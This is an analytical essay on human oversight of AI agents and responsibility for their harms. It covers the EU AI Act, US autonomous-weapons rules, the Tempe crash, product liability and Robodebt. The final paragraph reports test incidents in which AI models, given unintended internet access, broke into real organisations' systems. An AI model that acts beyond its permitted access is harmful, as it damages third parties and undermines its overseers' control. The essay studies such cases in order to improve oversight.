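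How much more deployers must do is disputed. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act requires providers to design for oversight and explain it, but doesn't clearly require deployers to put complex measures into practice. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system according to those instructions, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues find these duties surprisingly light, given that deployers are closest to what the system does.

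Article 26 arguably binds deployers more tightly than Gardhouse and colleagues allow. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(3), as reproduced by activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, preserves their freedom to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom would make little sense if deployers could ignore the measures. The more natural reading is that the shop must have someone check the sample but may choose who does it and when. Gardhouse and colleagues' argument is stronger where the instructions are vague, because then the deployer has little to comply with. A provider that wants to sell to busy shops also has a reason to keep its instructions undemanding.

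The Act also contains a weaker version of Green's proposal that an agency should justify an algorithm before using it. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, this requirement leaves out systems for managing employees and much else in the private sector, and an assessment done once or periodically can miss later changes in an agent's behavior. The deployer also doesn't need the public's approval to go ahead.

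### Two people for every match

The Act does require people to confirm each decision in one case, which is remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database). Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

This leaves most of the process automatic. A camera can scan 50,000 faces at a railway station without anyone approving a single comparison. Two people have to check a match only if somebody wants to act on it. They confirm only the identification, so two officers could correctly agree on who a man is and a third could still wrongly decide to detain him.

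Suppose each of the two reviewers would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. Both would confirm only 9% if their errors were independent, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may be misled by the same resemblance. The requirement that they work "separately" at least prevents one reviewer from endorsing the other's answer.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are among the most likely users of this technology, and Green's example of the London officers who trusted it too much suggests that they need the check. Nannini and colleagues overlook this exception when they call the obligation "absolute" for biometric identification.

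Still, Article 14(5) suggests that ordinary human oversight doesn't require a person to confirm each output. If it did, lawmakers would have had little reason to write a special confirmation rule for biometrics. They did not write one for loans or job applications.

### The position in December 2026

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which deals with products that already have their own EU safety rules. The GDPR already applies to the shop's instalment agent, but Article 14 won't apply for another year.

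Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't remove an AI system's high-risk status. This is consistent with the EU AI Act, which classifies most systems by their intended use. An agent meant to evaluate creditworthiness has a listed high-risk use whether or not a person approves its results. The Act exempts certain systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. Commission guidelines aren't binding even in final form, because the courts ultimately decide what the Act means, but regulators will probably rely on them.

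The position makes sense given how people perform when they check machines. If a system lost its high-risk status because a person signed off on its decisions, a company could avoid the duty to make oversight effective by using sign-off, the kind of oversight least likely to be effective.

Providers are also waiting for a standard. A European standard under the AI Act turns a general duty into specifications, and once the Commission has accepted it, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with that duty. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a working document in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies aimed to complete the programme in the last quarter of 2026 and had introduced a faster procedure for some of the most delayed drafts. Until the standard is finished, a provider has to work from the text of Article 14 and its own judgement.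 Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a guide to the article, but a provider that follows it isn't presumed to comply.

The standard will have to address what makes oversight "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clear criteria for this, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias or understand a system well enough. Someone could use a checklist to confirm that the shop's clerk attended a course on automation bias, but to find out whether she resists it, they would have to give her wrong scores and see what she does.

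### Does Article 14 work for agents?

The AI Act never mentions agents, but most of them fall under its definition of an AI system, which covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026. Without it, lawyers and philosophers have reached different conclusions about how a person can effectively oversee a system that takes thousands of actions.

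At one extreme, a provider could send every action to a person for review. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose. But it may not satisfy even the letter, because the article requires oversight to be *effective* and requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias. A provider whose product sends one clerk 2,000 requests a day would struggle to show that it meets either requirement.

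Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider's infrastructure assign every proposed action to a level of oversight. When an action needs a person's decision, the system should log the information it gave that person, what they decided and why, and what happened next. Without such records, they argue, a provider can show only that it designed a system for oversight, not that anyone exercised that oversight.

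Nannini and colleagues read the law as requiring prior human approval only for some actions, depending on the provider's risk assessment. If the risk that remains without prior approval is acceptable, people can review the action afterwards. If the action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system needs real-time safeguards, such as a confirmation prompt, a way to undo the action where that is possible, and limits that the deployer can adjust.

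They also suggest letting other tasks continue while one waits for approval. Suppose the instalment agent wants to report a customer's missed payment to a credit agency, update her address and send next month's invoices. The report could harm her credit record, so it waits for a person. The software would identify which of the other tasks depend on the report and continue with the rest. Once the person decides, it would check the dependent tasks again before running them, because the facts may have changed. A required approval would then cause much less delay, provided the software can identify the dependencies correctly.

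Baum and Laux put less weight on individual actions. They read Article 14 as requiring an overseer on the loop, and think that an overseer who is prepared and able to intervene may protect people better than the approvals that Article 22 seems to require. Baum and colleagues extend the argument to design-level oversight of agents. A provider's system that lets people inspect the agent's record helps meet Article 14(4)(a). Limits that people can state as reasons help them interpret the output, as (c) requires. The ability to revise those limits, along with tripwires and hand-offs to a person, helps meet (d) and (e).

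The match is good but incomplete because it leaves out (b), automation bias. Someone who reads a month's record through an AI-written summary could easily over-rely on the summary. Meeting (d) and (e) depends mostly on the tripwires, because a revised rule affects next week's applications but can't reverse today's refusal. So design-level oversight can probably satisfy Article 14 without approval of each action, but only if a person can also step in while the agent is running. Baum and colleagues accept this, since they treat the two as complements.

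Another legal problem with their proposal is that a deployer who writes detailed limits might become a provider. Under Article 25, this can happen when a deployer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing the limits could count as one. If it did, the shop's manager could take on all the provider's duties by trying to govern his agent carefully, so many managers would prefer to leave the defaults alone.

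The Act's definition of a substantial modification partly solves this problem. It covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. If the software firm has assessed the agent for instalment plans of up to €1,000, a manager who raises his own limit from €300 to €500 is using a setting the firm planned for. If he rewrites the agent's instructions so that it also screens job applicants, he has changed its intended purpose. Providers could help by stating the range of settings they have tested.

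Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that any of this gives people the control that Article 14(4) assumes. The overseer needs to understand the agent's behaviour as it happens and be able to halt or reverse it. Agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for her to understand what they are doing in time. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it. A rollback requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist once the agent has sent an email or a payment. The firm that sells the agent also depends on the company that made the underlying model, and the Act doesn't require that company to disclose enough for such detailed oversight.

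These difficulties are real, but they vary a lot between systems. The shop can hold each instalment refusal for an hour without much harm, and can stop the agent without leaving anything half finished. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to another database might do more damage. The objection is therefore strongest for fast agents whose actions are hard to undo, and fairly weak for agents that make one decision at a time about people who can wait.

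Where control really is impossible, Gardhouse and colleagues think the rules need to change because the Act doesn't fit agents, while Nannini and colleagues think the product has to change. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace, because it could not show that people can oversee the agent. They presented this in April 2026 as current law, but since the postponement it is better read as a warning about the law from December 2027. For decisions about loans and jobs, their conclusion fits the Act's text better, since Article 14 makes no exception for systems that are hard to oversee.

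### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The best-known American rule for these is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target.

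The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so its more concrete requirements are important. A weapon has to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This is an escalation trigger, like a rule that sends large refunds to a clerk, but with limits on time and area instead of money. The directive also requires realistic testing, and further tests after changes to the system.

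For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must give approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition joins them for the second. This is design-level oversight by much more senior people than the AI Act requires. A shop clerk with the right training and authority can satisfy Article 26, and no senior official has to approve the shop's agent.

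Some systems don't need the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks by targeting objects such as missiles. People have too little time to approve each interception, and the range of permitted targets is narrow. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is when officials will be under the most pressure to field a system early.

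The directive does not require a human decision close in time to each attack, which critics such as Asaro want. A commander may exercise judgement by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target, and the weapon then selects the individual targets. Whether that is enough depends on how much can change within the area after she chooses. Searching an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes leaves far less to the weapon than searching a town for a day.

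### Singapore's checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it. It then advises them to define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, particularly if the stakes are high or the action is irreversible, and to check that the approvers remain effective.

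The refund shop could easily follow this advice. Its cap already serves as a limit, and the clerk's required decision on larger claims serves as a checkpoint. The planted frauds would test whether she is still effective. The framework therefore comes closer than Article 14 to giving a manager specific instructions, though he faces no penalty for ignoring them.

Banks have more reason to heed the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises them. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that cover agents as well as older AI systems. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Higher-rated uses would need stronger controls, including human oversight. The board and senior management would be responsible for the whole process.

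The third rating is the most useful here. If one bank has a lending agent suggest decisions to an experienced loan officer and another lets the same agent decide by itself, the second bank relies on the agent more. But if the first bank's officer accepts 99 suggestions in 100, a supervisor should ask whether that bank relies on the agent any less. The SCHUFA judgment also depended on how often a low score led to a refusal, which a bank can work out from its own records.

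## Who answers for the outcome?

A company can follow every rule on oversight and still have a bad outcome to deal with. Suppose the refund shop sets its €100 cap with care and tests its clerk with planted frauds. Then, one weekend, its agent pays 400 fraudulent claims of €80 that no employee sees. If the owner asks who is responsible for the €32,000, she could mean any of four things:

- *Who caused the loss?* The fraudsters did, but so did the manager who set the cap and the firm that built the agent. People can help cause a loss without doing anything wrong.
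- *Who is to blame?* Blame requires a fault, such as carelessness. If the manager took reasonable care, he isn't to blame.
- *Who owes an explanation?* The owner can fairly ask the manager why the cap was €100, even if she thinks he chose it well.
- *Who owes compensation?* An insurer may have to pay for a loss it neither caused nor could have prevented.

Arguments about AI and responsibility often go wrong by answering one of these questions and treating the others as settled.

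### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, which is fair only if they can predict and control its behaviour. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its manufacturer and operator can't, in principle, predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that they can't be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

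The argument relies on a strict idea of prediction. The refund manager can't predict which €80 claim will be fraudulent, but he knows that some will be, just as a dog's owner knows that the dog might bite someone but not whom. Both can take precautions against the general danger, and we can blame them if they don't. The gap is more plausible when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. Even then, it concerns blame more than compensation, because a legislature can make a company pay for harm even if nobody was at fault.

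Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of a *control gap*, an idea they take from Hindriks and Veluwenkamp. On this view, the main problem is that people are running a system whose risks nobody has reduced to an acceptable level, and finding someone to blame wouldn't fix that.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and described how blame can fall on someone who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an association of ethnographers working in industry, a *moral* crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This may be deliberate or unintentional.

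One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. They made serious mistakes, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying manually.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink argues that people who oversee AI systems can become a "liability sponge", absorbing legal responsibility that would otherwise fall on the organisations that built or chose the system. If a shop has a clerk approve 2,000 refunds a day, it has her name on record beside every bad payment, whether or not she could have spotted any of them.

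Some of an overseer's mistakes are also predictable. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If it caused nearly half of a hospital's AI-assisted errors, disciplining each clinician would not remove it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, investigates such accidents but doesn't assign blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events:

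| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered an emergency and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
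| 0.02 | Still in control | Turned the wheel, taking over |

The designers had left a great deal to the operator. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't work out where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The system didn't warn the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system was designed not to brake hard just to make it less severe.

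The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

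The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. A rough calculation supports this. When the system first detected Herzberg, she was 107 metres away and in clear view. At 44 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the police thought possible on that road would have stopped in about 51 metres.

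Uber's management had made such inattention more likely. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it went from two people in each car to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. In the few checks it made over ten months, it found 18 people breaking the phone policy, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. According to the NTSB, long periods of distraction are a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber hadn't adequately recognised the risk.

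The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash.

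Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have stopped the car and was breaking a rule. But other people had decided to run the car without its backup braking, remove her colleague and leave the footage mostly unwatched. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had reversed these decisions. It had changed its radar's frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car and begun monitoring operators' attention in real time. These precautions were probably available before the crash, and they would have protected Herzberg even from a distracted operator.

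### Moving responsibility to a company

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes responsibility for the driving away from the person in the driving seat. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping it to that standard.

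While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is its "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light, she generally commits no offence. She remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. The car can signal her to take over, but it must allow her enough time to do so, and when that time runs out she is legally the driver again. The company faces fines, orders to put things right and the loss of its authorisation. It also commits a crime if it withholds important safety information from the regulator or gives the regulator false information.

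The Act changes the kind of responsibility as well as who has it. Nobody is guilty of careless driving when the car runs the light, and the regulator treats the mistake as a possible defect in an authorised product. A separate 2018 law covers compensation. It requires the insurer to pay the victim, then lets it recover the money from whoever was liable.

The Act wouldn't have protected Vasquez. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands above the wheel, so the car wouldn't have met the Act's test for driving itself and she would have remained its driver. The rule makes sense for companies, because it stops them from claiming that a car drives itself while relying on a person to catch its errors. But it leaves out safety drivers, who are among the people most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone. Workplace and testing laws need to protect them instead.

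Most of the scheme isn't in force yet. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026. The user-in-charge's immunity therefore hasn't taken effect, and we don't know how courts will decide whether a car gave her enough time to take over.

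A similar rule would suit the refund shop. The clerk would answer for a claim only if it reached her with the evidence and time she needed to judge it, so she would not answer for payments the agent made by itself.

### Answerable without fault

The UK Act assigns responsibility through legislation. Baum and colleagues think whoever sets an agent's rules already bears some moral responsibility. If the agent does harm that this person had a duty to guard against, they owe an explanation even if they did nothing wrong. The paper calls this *strict moral answerability*, a concept developed by co-author Maximilian Kiener. As in law, "strict" means that a person can be responsible without having acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently.

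Take the research-group leader whose secretary agent forwards an unpublished manuscript. The argument has four steps:

1. Her role gives her a duty to guard against certain harms, as a surgeon's does. One of them is the leak of her group's confidential work.
2. When she delegates her correspondence to an agent, she carries out this duty by writing its normative agenda, inspecting what it does and revising the agenda.
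3. What she must answer for afterwards depends on what she had a duty to guard against beforehand. This principle comes from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff.
4. So she must answer for the leak. The relevant question is whether her agenda and inspections were good enough for her role, and it doesn't matter whether she foresaw that particular email.

She can owe an answer without deserving blame, because she can reply in several ways. She can *justify* what happened by showing that sending the manuscript was right. She can offer an *excuse* by admitting that the agenda had a flaw but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. Or she can reply that the harm was outside her role, or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she should admit the fault and apologise, and blame may be appropriate.

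She owes an answer to the people whose interests the agenda was meant to protect, such as the collaborator who wrote the manuscript. According to Baum and colleagues, the collaborator keeps the right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent the manuscript.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. If a leak was unforeseeable, the group leader had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The group leader may have had no chance to stop this particular email, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general.

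This reply works when the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. Uber couldn't have known that this pedestrian would cross there that night, but it knew that people cross roads in unexpected places, and it trained its operators to look out for them. The reply is much weaker for a type of harm that nobody could have imagined, because nobody could have taken meaningful precautions against it. Strict answerability therefore narrows Matthias's gap but doesn't close it.

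It also closes a different gap from the one that worried him most. A student whose meetings the agent kept declining may be satisfied with an honest explanation and a change to the rules, but someone whose relative has died may find an explanation a poor substitute for blame and compensation. Baum and colleagues recognise this limit and treat compensation as a separate question.

### Four points of failure

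Someone who wants an answer needs to know whom to ask. Baum and colleagues distinguish four points at which design-level oversight can fail, and each points to a particular party. The same €32,000 loss could result from any of them:

| Failure | What happened in the refund shop | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manager capped each claim but set no limit on a run of similar ones | The manager |
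| Translation | He entered such a limit, but the product never turned it into something the agent could use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent had the limit in usable form and paid the claims anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | The log showed a run of similar claims in an earlier week, and nobody read it | The manager, or the provider if its log hid the pattern |

The Tempe crash shows why it helps to separate failures of specification, compliance and inspection. The car delayed its braking exactly as its designers intended, so the mistake was in the specification, not in compliance. The designers had made no allowance for jaywalkers and relied on an operator to make up for that. Leaving the footage unwatched was a failure of inspection. Uber had built and operated the system, so it would have had to answer for either failure.

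Responsibility is harder to divide when separate companies are involved. The manager may leave out a limit because the provider's settings page is confusing, or skip an inspection because the board gave him no time. Baum and colleagues accept that employers and regulators constrain what a person can write into an agenda. The board should therefore answer for the lack of time, or the manager becomes another crumple zone. Baum and colleagues also admit that translation and compliance failures may look like ordinary malfunctions, with no clear sign of who was at fault.

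### Moral luck

Suppose two managers at different shops set the same €100 cap with the same care. A fraud ring targets one of the shops. Only that shop's manager has a loss to explain, though the difference between the two managers is luck. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when something outside a person's control affects how we judge her.

Baum and colleagues reply that their account changes where luck enters but doesn't remove it. A person who approves single actions depends on luck for which bad actions come up on her shift, while a person who sets the rules depends on luck for whether they cover the cases that arise. They think this is still fair because answering for an outcome is different from being blamed for it, so an unlucky manager can give his reasons and show that he wasn't at fault.

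This is a reasonable reply in principle, but hindsight makes it harder to apply. Once the €32,000 is gone, a limit on similar claims will seem obvious, and the owner may treat a good explanation as an excuse. This gives the manager another reason to record why he chose the cap. The owner should also examine caps that haven't led to losses, because a manager who was careless has failed in the same duty even if he was lucky.

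### When several companies are involved

Baum and colleagues consider only a single human overseer, so their account doesn't cover many commercial systems. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, EU law regulates the model and the system separately, and different firms are often responsible for each. The deployer may be a third firm.

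Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's address to another. The model company had updated its model, the software firm hadn't retested the agent, and the shop had recently let the agent send emails. Baum and colleagues hold that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's, so when a person and a provider are both answerable, each is fully answerable. They therefore expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and regard the order in which people should answer as a manageable governance problem.

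If three firms all owe the customer an answer, each can send her to the next, and none may know the whole story. The woman who challenged her credit score in the SCHUFA case had this problem with only two companies. One option would be to make the shop answer first, because it chose the agent and the customer knows who it is. The shop would then need a contractual right to information from the other two firms. The British insurance rule similarly has someone pay the victim before the companies argue over who was at fault.

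The companies also need records that can settle the argument. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that even a tamper-proof log may lack the information needed to answer legal questions. To establish whether a person could have intervened, the record must show who had the authority to do so and how much time they had. The Tempe log shows that the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Without that timing, Vasquez would appear to have ignored a warning.

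The record must show who gave an agent permission to act, what the permission covered, and whether it was still valid when the agent acted. When several agents work in a chain, the record must also show where their information came from. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal and another is allowed to write to a trading desk. A list of these permitted actions wouldn't show whether the message contained anything from the papers. Even a record that traces information can be incomplete or false. Janssen plans to test whether such a record helps experts reach correct findings, but has not yet reported results.

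### Compensation under EU law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

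Proving this about an AI system could be very difficult, so the directive gives claimants some help. Bauer notes that it includes duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that a company can rebut. They work as follows:

- If the claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
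- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or the causal link is *likely*. The court then presumes it.

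Suppose a household agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying a disk. The parents can show that the photographs existed and that the agent deleted them, but they can't explain what happened inside the model. If the company refuses to hand over its logs, the court will presume a defect. If it hands them over and the experts still can't trace the error, the parents can try the last presumption, though they may still need to pay an expert to show that a defect was likely.

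A company can't reduce what it owes a victim by pointing to a third party who contributed to the damage. If a clerk approves an agent's action and a defect in the agent injures someone, the approval doesn't lower the victim's claim against the provider. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the bill. These rules work against the liability sponge and make it easier for victims to deal with long chains of companies. But a company can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The victim may then face something close to Matthias's gap.

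The directive also excludes many of the harms agents cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Property and data used exclusively for work don't count. The directive therefore doesn't cover the shop's €32,000, an honest customer's refused refund or a student's missed meetings.

It is aimed mainly at manufacturers and suppliers, so it fits translation and compliance failures better than a deployer's careless rules. Someone harmed by a deployer's rules usually has to rely on national law and prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with evidence in such cases, but withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025. Bauer reports that no replacement is planned.

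To recover its €32,000, the shop would have to rely on its contract with the software firm. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models contracts in which a provider promises to pay if the human oversight it has sold fails. If the client could lose v and has a chance θ of proving the failure, the promised payment L must satisfy

L ≥ v/θ

for the client to recover its loss on average. If the shop has a 50% chance of proving its case, the firm would have to promise €64,000. The chance is lower if the software that checks the agent uses the same underlying model, because the two may make the same mistakes.

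The software firm may not be able to pay €64,000, especially since some insurers began excluding generative AI in January 2026. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce a promised payment that exceeds the actual loss. English courts can allow more if the payment protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. But Bauer knows of no court that has accepted keeping skilled people available as such an interest. So the shop will probably bear much of the loss, even if the software firm was at fault.

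## When must a person still decide the individual case?

Someone who lives on benefits may not be able to survive a wrong decision the way the refund shop can survive a bad weekend. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a single rule to make hundreds of thousands of such wrong decisions.

### Robodebt

The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, tried to recover money from people whom the welfare department had supposedly overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview. The department compared the income people had declared each fortnight with what employers had reported to the tax office, often as one sum for a whole year. If the figures didn't match, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure,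 the software spread that figure evenly over the period and used the average to calculate what they should have received.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her employer reported A$13,000 for the year. The software divided this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it counted A$500 of income in each fortnight she was out of work. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she appears to have been overpaid A$175 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in total, and a 10% penalty brings the debt to about A$2,500. But she owes nothing, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

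The department had compared these records for years, but a mismatch used to start an investigation. Each year, officers chose about 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment, read them, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts during this online phase.

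Having someone sign each debt notice would not have fixed this. In 2015 the department tried a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures if nobody replied. A whistleblower later said that officers weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence the department already had, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The earlier officers had protected people because they could find out what someone had actually earned. An officer who has to apply the averaging rule works more slowly than the software and makes the same mistakes.

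Senior officials had many chances to stop:

- In late 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change.
- In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The Commission concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of its interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.
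- In early 2017, newspapers were full of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but officials misled his office, and he reported that the debts were accurate on the available information.
- Members of the appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions.
- In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on it.

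The government stopped averaging in November 2019, after two recipients went to court and the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Commission's totals were slightly lower. The government refunded the money and paid another A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that one official intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 and another misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but that there was too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

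Robodebt had hardly any design-level oversight, as supporters of that approach can fairly say. A manager who read the record and revised the rule would have dropped averaging by early 2017. But design-level oversight always depends on a few people doing this, and Robodebt shows how much harm can follow when they don't. The officers who used to contact employers could have prevented many of the wrong debts even while their superiors were protecting the scheme.

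### The misconfigured tests of 2026

Well-meaning people can also get a design wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which an AI model had to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. In three incidents, models got into the systems of real organisations. For most of that time, they treated what they found as part of the exercise.

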